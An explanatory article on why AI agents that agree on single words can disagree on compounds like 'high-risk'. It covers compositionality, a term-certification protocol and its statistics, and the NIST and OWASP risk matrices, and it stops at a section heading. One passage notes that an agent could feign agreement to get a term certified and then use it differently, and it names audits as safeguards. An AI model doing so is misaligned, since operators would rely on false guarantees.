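# When AI agents agree on words but not on their combinations

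## How the meaning of a phrase depends on its words

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with little human supervision. Organisations have begun to run several agents together, and these agents mostly pass instructions to one another in ordinary language. For that to work, two agents have to apply both the words they exchange and the phrases built from those words to the same things. Agents that apply the words in the same way may still apply the phrases differently.

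The standard example comes from *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing whether two agents share a vocabulary. A policy agent tells an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases". If the policy agent counts any case that raises a concern as high-risk, but the execution agent counts only severe ones, the execution agent misses cases that the policy agent wanted flagged. If the readings are reversed, it flags many routine cases. Neither mismatch causes a crash, and both agents are enforcing the policy as they read it, so the people in charge may learn of the problem only after a breach.

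Schoenegger and colleagues propose testing agents on single words before deployment to catch such mismatches. They concede that two agents can pass the tests on "high" and "risk" but still differ on what "high-risk" means.

Agents can also misunderstand each other over a single word. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, describes a hypothetical blackout in which one agent manages a city's electricity grid and another writes the public announcements. The grid agent steadies a substation and reports that "Substation 7 is now stable". The agent means that the substation is within its technical limits and no longer threatens to bring down others, but is still fragile and cannot take a full load. The announcements agent, trained on crisis-communication templates, takes "stable"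 to mean "fixed" and tells residents to go back to normal power use. Thousands of them switch on appliances at once, and the substation overloads and causes a second, worse blackout.

A test on the word "stable" could have exposed that gap. If a tester described to both agents a substation that is within its limits but cannot carry a full load, and asked each whether it is "stable", their answers would conflict. With "high-risk", separate tests on "high" and "risk" may show no conflict, even if the agents disagree about what the phrase means.

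### Terms, compounds and the rule that joins them

To say exactly how this can happen, a few words need fixed senses.

- A term is a single word or label that agents use and that someone can test them on, such as "risk".
- A compound is an expression built from two or more terms, such as "high-risk".
- An event is an observable case, such as a message or a transaction, on which a tester asks an agent whether an expression applies.
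- A verdict is the agent's answer on an event: assent, dissent or neutral.
- The extension of an expression, for a given agent, is the set of events to which that agent applies it.
- A composition rule is the rule by which an agent gets the meaning of a compound from the meanings of its terms.

The idea that such a rule exists is the principle of compositionality, which most current work in semantics takes for granted. According to the principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) presents it, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts together fix the meaning of the whole. The most common argument for it is that people understand sentences they have never met before, which would be hard to explain if they could not work out the whole from the parts. The logician Richard Montague gave the principle an algebraic form:

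m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

Here F is a rule of grammar that joins the expressions e₁ to eₖ into a longer one, m assigns meanings, and G is the function that goes with F and computes the meaning of the longer expression. If F joins "Caesar" to "conquered Gaul", then G takes the man and the set of people who conquered Gaul, and returns "true" if he is in the set.

For a compound of two terms, X and Y, the grammar stays the same throughout, so F can drop out of the notation. With two agents, everything else needs an index. Write mᵢ(X) for agent i's extension for X, and rᵢ for agent i's composition rule:

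mᵢ(XY) = rᵢ(mᵢ(X), mᵢ(Y)), for i = 1, 2

Suppose the agents agree perfectly on the terms, so that m₁(X) = m₂(X) and m₁(Y) = m₂(Y). If r₁ and r₂ are the same rule, then m₁(XY) = m₂(XY), because the same rule applied to the same inputs gives the same output. If the rules differ, the agents may disagree on XY. The argument also assumes that the equation is true, which means that the extension of the compound depends only on the extensions of X and Y.

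In an invented example, two agents at a bank review ten payments. Both apply "high" to payments 1 to 4, which are large, and "risk" to payments 3 to 6, which go to doubtful recipients. The first agent calls a payment high-risk when both words apply, so it flags 3 and 4. The second agent, set up to be cautious, calls a payment high-risk when either word applies, so it flags 1 to 6. The agents agree on where each word applies, but because they combine the words by different rules, they disagree about whether four of the ten payments are high-risk.

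The principle of compositionality, in its ordinary form, allows two languages to share words and grammar but differ in what some sentences mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example by the philosopher Zoltán Szabó, a language called Crypto-English. It has the words and grammar of English, with English meanings, except that two sentences have swapped meanings. "Elephants are grey" means that Julius Caesar conquered Gaul, and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul" means that elephants are grey. Taken alone, Crypto-English passes the usual tests of compositionality as well as English does. Each language has its own function from the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole, and someone would notice the oddity only by comparing the two.

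A stronger version of the principle requires a single function for all possible human languages, which would rule out Crypto-English. It is hard to see why AI agents would have to meet that requirement. Schoenegger and colleagues note that fine-tuning, different system prompts and separate updates can each shift how agents use words, even when the agents start from the same model. There is no obvious reason why these changes would affect only the words and not the ways of combining them.

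### When the extensions are not enough

The other assumption, that the compound depends only on the two extensions, fails for ordinary phrases. If all the surgeons in a town are cooks and all the cooks are surgeons, then "surgeon" and "cook" have the same extension there. The skilful surgeons and the skilful cooks may still be different people, since someone can be skilful at surgery but not at cooking.

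Keenan (2015) makes this argument in *Individuals Explained Away*, using heart surgeons and portrait painters as examples. Keenan's general claim is that ext(p) = ext(q) can hold while ext(F(p)) ≠ ext(F(q)), where p and q are the properties that two such nouns express, F is an evaluative adjective like "skilful", and ext gives the extension. No function of extensions can produce that result, because a function has to return the same output for the same input. Changing the composition rule therefore does not help unless the rule is given a further input.

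Keenan takes that input to be what one must know to tell whether someone is a surgeon, which differs from what one must know to recognise a cook. Philosophers call this the word's intension. On a common account dating back to Rudolf Carnap, an intension gives the word's extension in every possible situation, including the actual one. Many modifiers, such as "female", depend only on the extension. Keenan notes that if the heart surgeons and the poker players are the same people, then the female heart surgeons and the female poker players are too.

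Two agents may pick out exactly the same people as surgeons, even though one goes by licences and the other by hospital records. When asked for the skilful surgeons, one may rank them by qualifications and the other by how many patients survive. Testers can't tell from the agents' verdicts on "surgeon" why each agent counts someone as one. They could distinguish "surgeon" from "cook" by adding imaginary cases, such as surgeons who cannot cook, but they still wouldn't know how either agent grades surgeons.

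The speaker's purpose can also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from the philosopher Charles Travis, in which someone paints a brown maple leaf green. "This leaf is green" seems true when the speaker is sorting leaves for decoration and false when the speaker is identifying the species. Some philosophers take this as evidence against compositionality. Others keep the principle by saying that the meaning of "green" itself changes with the context. On either view, two agents sorting leaves need the same purpose to agree on whether the leaf is green.

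### Kinds of modifier

How much agreement on single terms helps agents agree on a phrase depends on the modifier. *Compositionality and coercion in semantics* (Partee, 2007) gives the usual classification of modifiers, based on how the extension of the phrase relates to that of the noun.

"Carnivorous" is intersective, which means that the carnivorous mammals are exactly the things that are both carnivorous and mammals. If two agents agree on both terms and both treat the adjective as intersective, they also agree on "carnivorous mammal".

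"Skilful" is subsective, which means that a skilful surgeon is always a surgeon. The extension of the phrase therefore lies inside that of the noun, but the two terms do not determine which part of it. In Partee's example, Francis is a skilful surgeon and also a violinist, but it does not follow that Francis is a skilful violinist. Agents that agree on "surgeon" therefore agree only on the set that contains all the skilful surgeons.

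On the traditional view, "counterfeit" is privative, meaning that nothing it describes belongs to the noun's category, so a counterfeit banknote is not a banknote. Partee doubts that any adjective is privative. People ask "Is that gun real or fake?", and the question makes sense only if "gun" can cover fakes. She proposes that the noun's meaning widens to include fakes when it is used with a word like "fake" or "real". Part of her evidence is from Polish, where speakers can split an adjective from its noun and put the two at opposite ends of a sentence. "Counterfeit" can be split off in this way, as "skilful" can, but "alleged", which leaves open whether the noun applies, cannot. If Partee is right, a test on the noun alone would miss this wider meaning, because the noun has it only when used with such adjectives.

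*Two theories about adjectives* (Kamp, 1975) describes a theory that covers all these adjectives at once. It treats the meaning of an adjective as a function from noun meanings to noun meanings, so "clever" turns the meaning of "man" into that of "clever man" and the meaning of "poodle" into that of "clever poodle". On this view, much of r in the formula is part of the adjective's meaning. A tester who asks about "high" without a noun is asking about a function without giving it an input, so the agent has to supply its own.

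### What "high" needs

"High" is a gradable adjective, like "tall" and "expensive", because things can be more or less high. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, Kennedy and McNally analyse such adjectives using a scale, a cut-off and a comparison class. The scale is an ordered set of degrees along a dimension such as height or cost. The cut-off, which they call the standard of comparison, is the degree a thing must exceed for the adjective to apply. The comparison class is the group of similar things that sets the cut-off, typically through the group's average or norm.

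Their example is the sentence "The Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive". The sentence is false if the mission is compared with other space missions, because Pathfinder was cheap for a NASA project, but true if it is compared with other things named "Pathfinder", which include compasses, mountain bikes and sport utility vehicles.

The noun does not always determine the comparison class for an adjective like "tall". Partee gives the example of a "really tall snowman", which we expect to be taller if linguistics students built it than if a two-year-old did.

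In one family of theories that Kennedy surveys in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, the context, not the adjective, has to supply the cut-off, which is a value that divides the things a word is true of from the things it is false of. This is one way to explain why "tall" is vague while "taller than" is not. If Kim is five millimetres taller than Lee, "Kim is taller than Lee" is plainly true, but hardly anyone would call Kim tall and Lee not tall because of that difference. So an instruction to flag everything riskier than a named case would leave less room for error than one to flag everything high-risk. It would probably still leave some, because Kennedy finds the contrast less clear for words with several dimensions, such as "clever" and "good", and risk has at least two dimensions, the likelihood of a harm and its severity.

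The bank's two agents could disagree about a payment with a 2% chance of being fraudulent. One agent compares it with all card payments, where the average chance is, say, 0.1%, and accepts the label "high-risk". The other compares it with payments already held for review, where the average is, say, 10%, and rejects the label. Both use the same scale and count anything above the average as high. Tests of "high" on prices and temperatures, and of "risk" on payments, could have found perfect agreement between them.

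### Four sources of divergence

All of this takes for granted that an agent does build the compound from its terms. It may not. The principle of compositionality leaves open what the parts are, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* notes, and a frozen expression like "a lot of" can count as a single unit. "High-risk" can become such a unit wherever a rulebook defines it. Two agents that have passed a test on each term can therefore contradict each other on the compound for any of four reasons, and more than one may be at work in the same case:

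- Different rules. The agents start from the same extensions and combine them differently, like the bank agents that required both words or either.
- Missing information. The compound depends on something that the single-term test never captured, such as a comparison class, a way of grading surgeons or the purpose of the sorting.
- Stipulated definitions. A statute, a contract or a company policy fixes the meaning of the compound as a whole, whatever its words ordinarily mean. An agent that follows the text and an agent that works from the words can then disagree, although neither has misunderstood a word.
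- Small disagreements that add up. No practical test demands perfect agreement on a term. Suppose two agents contradict each other on 5 events in 100 for "high" and on 5 others for "risk", and both call an event high-risk when both words apply. They can then contradict each other on as many as 10 events in 100 for "high-risk". If only 20 of the 100 events count as high-risk for at least one of the agents, those 10 are half of them.

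## A protocol that certifies single terms

*Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of standards for passing messages between AI agents, finds that most deal with delivering a message and giving it a valid form, but not with whether the sender and receiver understand it alike. According to the survey, that understanding requires shared vocabularies and stable identifiers for concepts. But a shared vocabulary may not be enough, because two agents can hold the same definition and still apply it to different cases.

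Schoenegger and colleagues test how agents apply a word, regardless of how they define it. They take the idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who used "stimulus meaning" to refer to the situations that would prompt a speaker to assent to an expression or dissent from it. If two agents assent and dissent in nearly all the same situations, the protocol treats the word as shared.

### From events to a certified core

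The protocol takes two agents and a list of terms, and runs through the same steps for each term:

1. Testers gather events that both agents can observe. Each event has a public identifier, so that anyone can check later that both agents answered about the same thing.
2. Each agent gives a verdict on each event, and the verdicts go into a public ledger.
3. The testers set aside the events on which either agent was neutral. Among the k events that remain, called comparisons here, they count the contradictions, where one agent assented and the other dissented.
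4. From that count they compute an upper bound on the contradiction rate.
5. The term passes if the bound is no higher than the threshold τ and if the comparisons make up a large enough share of all the events. That minimum share is the coverage floor.

The identifiers matter because agents may use different names for the same thing. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a paper on industrial AI agents, describes a platform on which agents could refer to one part of a factory as "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area". If each agent filed its verdicts under its own name for the place, nobody could match them up.

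The coverage floor excludes terms that the agents hardly use. Suppose two agents see 1,000 events, agree on 60 of them and leave the other 940 neutral. Their contradiction rate is zero, but they agreed on only 6% of the events, so a floor of 10% would exclude the term.

The terms that pass form the certified core, and the agents then use only those terms in any communication of consequence. Schoenegger and colleagues call this core-guarded reasoning. It reduces the agents' vocabulary. A stricter threshold admits fewer terms but allows less disagreement and gives a stronger guarantee for each. The paper suggests setting the threshold, τ, at 0.02 to 0.05 where safety is critical and 0.10 to 0.20 for exploratory work.

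A certificate can also go out of date. On the platform in *The Semantic Training Gap*, nothing ensured that two agents were using the same version of their definitions, so one could have version 1 of the list of factory stations while the other had version 2. A test passed when both had version 1 would be little evidence that they still agreed after one of them changed versions. The protocol therefore includes recertification, in which testers repeat the test and drop any term that no longer passes. It also includes renegotiation, in which the agents try to restore a dropped term by settling on one agent's reading of it. They choose the reading using a rule of thumb based on how entrenched each one is. Schoenegger and colleagues describe this last part as a sketch.

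### How many comparisons a certificate takes

The observed contradiction rate is unreliable when there are few comparisons. Two agents that contradict each other on 20% of events would show no contradiction in ten comparisons about one time in nine. The protocol therefore uses an upper bound on the rate, which is well above the observed rate in a small sample and gets closer to it as the sample grows.

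Schoenegger and colleagues use the Wilson bound. With x contradictions in k comparisons, write p̂ = x/k for the observed rate. The bound is

U = [p̂ + z²/2k + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

where z depends on the error level δ. For δ = 0.05, z is about 1.645 and z² about 2.706. If the agents never contradict each other, p̂ is zero and the formula shrinks to

U = z²/(k + z²)

With 51 comparisons and no contradictions, U is 5.04%, just above a 5% threshold. With 52, it is 4.95%, and the term passes. One contradiction raises the number of comparisons needed to 87, and two raise it to 118.

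Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, trace the method to a 1927 paper by Wilson and recommend the two-sided version for samples of 40 or fewer, partly because its formula is simple. The method approximates the distribution of the number of contradictions with a smooth, symmetrical bell curve, but the count is always a whole number and its distribution is lopsided at low rates. Brown and colleagues point out that this lopsidedness can cause larger errors in a one-sided bound, the kind certification uses, than the restriction to whole numbers does.

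If two agents contradict each other at a true rate of 5% of events, the probability of a clean record over 52 comparisons is 0.95⁵², or 6.9%. The test was supposed to pass such a pair at most 5% of the time.

The Clopper–Pearson method uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, give its upper limit for k clean comparisons as 1 − δ^(1/k), which falls below 5% at 59 comparisons. Engineers use the same calculation to decide how many faultless trials a piece of equipment needs. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, calculates that 29 trials without a failure, or 46 with one, are enough to claim 90% reliability with 95% confidence. For two agents, 29 clean comparisons would support a τ of 0.10.

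The gap between the two methods looks about the same across the thresholds Schoenegger and colleagues suggest. The figures below are for clean records and δ = 0.05.

| Threshold τ | Comparisons needed, Wilson | Comparisons needed, exact | Chance that a pair with a true rate of τ passes the Wilson test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 133 | 149 | 6.8% |
| 0.05 | 52 | 59 | 6.9% |
| 0.10 | 25 | 29 | 7.2% |
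| 0.20 | 11 | 14 | 8.6% |

The two methods often give the same answer. At τ = 0.05 and with 59 to 86 comparisons, both accept a clean record and reject a record with even one contradiction. They differ between 52 and 58 comparisons, where only the Wilson bound accepts a clean record, and between 87 and 92, where only the Wilson bound accepts a single contradiction. Krishnamoorthy and Peng found the same pattern in one-sided tests more generally, where the Wilson-type test coincides with the exact test whenever it keeps its error within the stated level. A tester who runs the fewest comparisons that the Wilson bound allows will therefore run 52, a number at which the bound wrongly accepts a clean record.

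Statisticians tolerate this because the exact method is cautious, and its bounds in small samples are often higher than they need to be. But Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, note that the excess caution becomes negligible as samples grow. They also propose a looser standard, which lets a method fall short of its stated confidence at particular rates if it makes up the shortfall over a narrow range around them. The Wilson method fails that standard too. Because the protocol is meant to offer a guarantee, the exact method seems worth seven more comparisons per term.

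### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Under the paper's soundness theorem, the bound guarantees that a certified term's true contradiction rate is no higher than τ, with probability at least 1 − δ. With the Wilson bound, this guarantee holds only approximately. At 52 comparisons and a true rate of 5%, the failure probability is 6.9%, above the theorem's limit of 5%. The testers can fix this by switching to the exact bound or by stating the guarantee with a somewhat larger δ.

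The theorem is also easy to misread, whichever bound is used. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) stress in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* that a confidence level describes a procedure over many repetitions, not the chance that a particular interval contains the true value once the data are in. For certification, this means that a term with a contradiction rate above τ has at most a 5% chance of passing, not that 95% of the terms in a certified core are sound.

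The difference can be large. In an invented vocabulary of 100 terms, suppose the agents contradict each other 1% of the time on 10 terms and slightly more than 5% of the time on the other 90. The testers use the exact method with 59 comparisons per term, so only terms with clean records pass. A good term has a 55% chance of a clean record, so five or six of the 10 are certified. A bad term has a chance of just under 5%, but there are 90 of them, so four or five are certified as well. Nearly half of the certified core is then above the threshold, although each test kept to its error level. How far operators can trust a core therefore depends on how well the agents agreed to begin with, which the test does not measure directly.

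The same example shows how a strict test rejects good terms. Almost half of the terms with a 1% contradiction rate fail, because a single contradiction in 59 comparisons disqualifies a term. With more comparisons, the test could allow a few contradictions, and many of these terms would pass.

Two further conditions have to hold. The formulas assume that the events are independent draws from the kind of traffic the agents will meet later, so a bank that tests its agents on domestic payments learns little about how they will treat foreign ones. The agents also have to answer honestly, since an agent could feign agreement on a term to get it into the core and then use it differently. Schoenegger and colleagues judged in February 2026 that this was probably beyond current systems, because the agent would have to recognise the test, keep up a consistent pretence and switch back later. The guarantee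 therefore needs regular review as agents become more capable. The paper mentions audits at random times and held-back test events as safeguards for such agents.

### Six colour terms and six moderation labels

Schoenegger and colleagues first tried the protocol in simulations with six colour terms and 1,000 events. They varied how far the two agents' meanings diverged and compared disagreement with and without the restriction to the core.

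| | Random noise only | Moderate drift | High divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement when agents use all six terms | 2.1% | 7.4% | 40.7% |
| Disagreement when agents keep to the core | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Average number of terms in the core | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

Where the agents' meanings really diverge, the restriction reduces disagreement to about 2%. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the test rejects many terms. In the noise-only condition, the agents mean the same things and differ only through random error, yet the test still rejects more than two of the six terms on average. In the high-divergence condition, the protocol certified nothing in 95 of 100 runs. The 1.8% figure can describe only the other five runs, because agents without certified terms have nothing to disagree about. Certifying nothing is the right result for agents whose meanings are random, but "cut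 from 40.7% to 1.8%" makes it sound as if those agents could still work together.

Another simulation ran for 50 rounds and introduced a change in meaning at round 10. When the core stayed frozen, disagreement on core terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Recertification found the term that had drifted and removed it, which brought disagreement back to about 2% but shrank the core from 4.4 terms to 3.5. Renegotiation then raised it to 4.0.

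For a test on real language models, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to moderate online content with the labels "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". Each copy learned from 150 examples, with the labels distributed differently in the two sets so that the copies would follow different policies. With τ = 0.06 and 120 audit events, two of the six labels passed, "benign" with no contradictions and "sensitive" with a contradiction rate of 2%. On 50 held-out events, disagreement was 5.3% with all six labels and 2.6% with the two certified ones.

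This is evidence that the procedure runs on real models, but weak evidence about how much it helps. Two labels on 50 events give at most 100 comparisons, so a rate of 2.6% means at most two or three contradictions. Two contradictions in 77 comparisons would give that rate, and the exact upper confidence limit for such a result is about 8%, which is above the threshold. With all six labels, the agents disagreed 5.3% of the time, already below the 6% the testers would tolerate, although some labels may have been much worse than the average. To halve that rate, the agents gave up "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which are most of the words a moderator needs to act.

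Neither experiment included a compound. The simulated agents never had to apply "dark red", and the moderators never had to apply "sensitive but benign", although "sensitive" and "benign" had each passed. "Sensitive but benign" would have been a good test, because one moderator might apply it only to posts that are harmless by the ordinary standard, and the other to posts that are harmless compared with others on sensitive subjects.

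### What a verdict on "high" is about

Colour terms suit this kind of test because a tester can show two agents a patch and ask whether it is blue, and the patch itself provides most of what they need to answer. "High" is less suitable because it needs a scale, a cut-off and a comparison class, and an event may not provide any of them.

Suppose testers want to certify "high" for the two agents at the bank. They show both agents a payment of €4,000 to a new recipient and ask whether "high" applies. The word could describe the payment's amount, its fee or its chance of being fraudulent. Even if the agents settle on the amount, the answer depends on the kind of purchase, since €4,000 is high for a grocery bill but low for a house.

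A careful agent would answer "neutral". If either agent does so often enough, the coverage floor keeps "high" out of the core. If the agents instead assume different comparisons, one comparing the payment to household spending and the other to company transfers, they contradict each other and the term fails. Either way, the protocol correctly excludes a word that the agents could not rely on.

A problem arises when the agents fill the gap in the same way. Two agents built on the same model might both take "high" to mean "a large amount for a private customer", agree on every payment and pass the test easily. The certificate would then be accurate for "high" when applied to amounts. But "high-risk" applies "high" to risk, where the agents may use quite different cut-offs and comparison classes. A verdict of "assent" in the ledger does not show which scale or class the agent used, so a reader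 could not tell from the ledger that the certificate does not cover "high" in "high-risk".

Testers can ask about some gradable adjectives without naming a class of things to compare with. A worktop is wet if there is any water on it, and a door is closed if it isn't open at all. A protocol for single terms should work better for words like these than for "high", "large" or "severe".

There is also some evidence that language models are bad at the kind of question a tester would ask. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) compares how well models judge which of two political parties cares more about an issue with how well they place a single party on a scale. The models were much better at ordering parties than at placing them. Even with credit for answers one step off, they scored 58.8% on placement, below the 80.7% they would have scored by always giving the same answer. The paper's explanation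 is that people often write that one party cares more than another but seldom write down the underlying figures. It predicts the same weakness for severity and risk, though it did not test them. If the prediction holds, asking two agents whether a single case is "high" relies on their weaker ability, and they may agree more because they share a default answer than because they mean the same thing by the word.

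*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) studies how one model, Claude Haiku, turns ten vague words of degree into numbers. One pattern it reports is "context dominance", meaning that the situation affects the number more than the choice of word does. The experiment didn't test other models, but if they behave the same way, a verdict on a word like "high" in one setting would be weak evidence about the same word in another.

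### Why the certificate stops at the term

The paper's guarantee covers only single terms. Its result on reproducibility applies to "each individual certified term", and Schoenegger and colleagues list the focus on single terms as their approach's first limitation. They discuss "high-risk" there but don't estimate how often two agents would disagree on a compound in this way. Their plans for future work include larger groups of agents, terms that are certified in some contexts and not in others, and a better method of renegotiation, but not compounds.

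This leaves it unclear what agents confined to the core may say. On a strict reading, they may use only expressions that have passed the test as a whole. "High-risk" has not passed, so the policy agent cannot tell the execution agent to flag high-risk cases, even if "high" and "risk" are each certified. On a looser reading, agents may send any message whose individual words have all passed. The policy agent can then send the instruction, but the guarantee does not cover "high-risk", the phrase that matters most in it. The remark about "high-risk" makes sense only on the looser reading, because on the strict one the agents could not use the phrase.

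A word like "sensitive" may mean one thing in medicine and another in politics, so Schoenegger and colleagues propose drawing the test events from both fields. If both agents adjust the word to the field in the same way, their verdicts will agree throughout and the term will pass. If only one agent adjusts it, their verdicts will conflict and the term will fail, as it should, because the operators can't rely on it.

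The answer works only if each field makes up enough of the sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons are medical, and the agents contradict each other on 30 of those and on none of the others. Their overall contradiction rate is 3% and the Wilson bound is about 4%, so "sensitive" passes at τ = 0.05 even though the agents disagree on 30% of the medical cases. Schoenegger and colleagues accept that the protocol suits only uses where the events cover the relevant contexts well. A separate test for each field would catch this case, and is similar to their plan to certify terms by context.

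Better sampling of this kind does not help much with compounds. If two agents read "sensitive" differently in medicine, testing that word on the right events will reveal the difference. But if they combine "high" and "risk" by different rules, their verdicts on each word may still match, however many events the testers add and from however many fields. Even if the two agents at the bank agreed on a million payments for each word, the testers could not tell from those verdicts whether an agent calls a payment "high risk" only when both words apply or when either does.

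Wider sampling helps with part of the problem. If the agents differ over what to compare a payment with, events that state a comparison class, such as "high for a card payment" and "high for a payment under review", could reveal the difference. But the testers would then be asking about longer expressions instead of the bare term. The most direct remedy, putting "high-risk" on the list and testing it as if it were a single word, also tests a longer expression. The protocol allows this because its steps are the same for any expression to which an agent can assent or dissent. The resulting certificate would cover "high-risk" but leave "high-value", "low-risk" and "high-risk customer" untested.

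## Two risk-rating schemes that combine the same inputs differently

Security teams often rate how likely a problem is and how much harm it would do, then look up the overall risk rating in a table called a risk matrix. The matrix is a written composition rule. If two agents agree on all the likelihood and harm ratings but use different matrices, any disagreement about which risks are high comes only from the difference between the matrices.

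One such matrix appears in the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (Special Publication 800-30 Revision 1, 2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for federal agencies. Another is part of the Risk Rating Methodology from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. NIST rates likelihood and impact on five levels, from very low to very high, and OWASP uses three. If NIST's "moderate" means the same as OWASP's "medium", the schemes share three levels. Their tables combine these levels as follows.

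| NIST | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Low | Moderate | High |
| Moderate likelihood | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Low likelihood | Low | Low | Low |

| OWASP | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium likelihood | Low | Medium | High |
| Low likelihood | Note | Low | Medium |

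The tables agree in three of the nine cells: moderate likelihood with moderate impact, and the two cells that pair a low rating with a moderate one. When both ratings are low, NIST's result is Low and OWASP's is Note, one level below Low. In the other five cells, OWASP's result is one level higher than NIST's. When one rating is high and the other is low, NIST's result is Low and OWASP's is Medium. When one is high and the other is moderate, NIST's result is Moderate and OWASP's is High. When both are high, NIST's result is High and OWASP's is Critical.

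Within these nine cells, NIST's result is always the lower of the two ratings, so a risk is High only if both its likelihood and its impact are high. In OWASP's table, each step up in either rating raises the result by one step, so a risk with one high rating and one medium rating is still High. NIST therefore rates one cell High, and OWASP rates three cells High or above.

### A thousand security reports

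In an invented example, two agents review 1,000 security reports and agree on the likelihood and impact of every one. The reports are spread over the nine cells like this:

| Number of reports (invented) | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| Moderate likelihood | 150 | 120 | 60 |
| Low likelihood | 300 | 150 | 50 |

Someone tells both agents to flag high-risk reports. If the agents take this to mean "High or above", the one with NIST's table flags 30 reports and the one with OWASP's table flags 150. They contradict each other on 120 reports, or 12%. If they look for the exact label "High", the first agent flags the same 30, but the second flags only the 120 reports in the two cells marked High, because it labelled the other 30 Critical. No report is on both lists, and the contradiction rate rises to 15%.

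These agents would pass certification on "high likelihood" and "high impact" but fail on "high-risk" at a threshold of 5% or 10%. In the opening example, if the policy agent used OWASP's table and the execution agent used NIST's, the execution agent would miss 120 of the 150 reports that the policy agent wanted flagged.

These rates depend on the caseload. If only 20 of the 1,000 reports fell in the two disputed cells and 30 still had high ratings on both scales, the contradiction rate on "High or above" would be 2%. With so many comparisons, that is low enough to pass a 5% threshold, but the execution agent would still miss 20 of the 50 reports it should flag.

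### How close the two rules are

The gap between the tables may result from how each scheme treats borderline cases, though it looks like a difference in attitude to risk. *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (Stoneburner, Goguen and Feringa, 2002), the edition that the 2012 guide replaced, multiplied likelihood by impact and got the same nine ratings as NIST's current table. It scored likelihood as 1.0, 0.5 or 0.1 and impact as 100, 50 or 10. A product above 50 was High, one above 10 and up to 50 was Medium, and one from 1 to 10 was Low.

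High likelihood with medium impact gives 1.0 × 50 = 50, and medium likelihood with high impact gives 0.5 × 100 = 50. Both products lie exactly on the boundary between Medium and High, and the rule rates them Medium. The two cells that pair high with low both give 10, on the boundary between Low and Medium, and the rule rates them Low. If the rule put borderline products in the higher band instead, all four cells would match OWASP's table, and the two schemes would differ only in their names for the lowest and highest cells. OWASP also starts from the formula "Risk = Likelihood * Impact", so two agents could both truthfully say that they multiply likelihood by impact and still disagree about these four cells.

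The current NIST table no longer follows from multiplying its scores. The guide scores likelihood and impact the same way: 10 for very high, 8 for high, 5 for moderate, 2 for low and 0 for very low. The table rates very high likelihood with low impact as Low, but low likelihood with very high impact as Moderate, although both products are 20. Multiplication could reproduce the table only if likelihood and impact had different scores. The guide notes that its risk model does not specify algorithms for combining values.

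An agent that had seen only the nine shared cells could not work out the rest of NIST's table, because both taking the lower rating and the multiplication from 2002 fit all nine. Taking the lower rating would rate a risk with low likelihood and very high impact as Low, but the full table rates it Moderate. The rule is wrong in five of the table's 25 cells, each time rating a risk with high or very high impact one level too low.

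Many other tables are possible. *Eliciting and combining decision criteria using a limited palette of utility functions*, a paper on assessing the risk from plant pests, observes that people usually fill in such tables cell by cell, so no single rule describes the whole table. It offers five matrices built on simple rules, which differ in how far the lower rating holds back the higher one, and nine variants. SimpleRisk, which makes a commercial risk-management tool, gives an example in which its default matrix rates a risk High, at 7.49 out of 10, while OWASP's table rates the same likelihood and impact Medium.

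### Agreement on the inputs

The discussion so far assumes that the agents agree on every likelihood and impact, but with these two schemes they may well not. NIST counts scores from 21 to 79 out of 100 as moderate. OWASP counts scores from 3 up to but not including 6, out of 9, as medium, which is roughly the middle third of the scale. A likelihood 70% of the way up the scale is therefore moderate for NIST and high for OWASP. This comparison is rough, because NIST warns that scores of this kind do not keep their meaning outside the assessment they were made for, and the schemes arrive at their scores differently. For accidents, NIST's "high" likelihood can mean 10 to 100 times a year, whereas OWASP averages eight factors, such as the attacker's skill and how easy the flaw is to find.

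A test on single terms could catch this kind of mismatch. People have trouble agreeing on ratings even within one scheme. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, found that assessors rating leisure activities and travel could rate the same hazard very differently, even after long reflection. They traced the differences to people's worldviews and beliefs, so a more detailed scale would probably not remove them.

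Two agents with the same table and the same scores may still disagree about which score counts as the impact. OWASP distinguishes the technical impact of an attack, such as lost data, from the business impact, such as lost money. In its worked example, the likelihood averages 4.375, which is medium. The technical impact averages 7.25, which is high, giving a risk rating of High. The business impact averages 2.25, which is low, giving a rating of Low. OWASP says to use the business impact if good information about it is available, and otherwise the technical impact. An agent with access to the company's accounts and an agent without it could both follow that instruction correctly and rate the same flaw two levels apart. Replacing one agent's table would not help, because the disagreement comes from missing information.

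### Cox's critique of risk matrices

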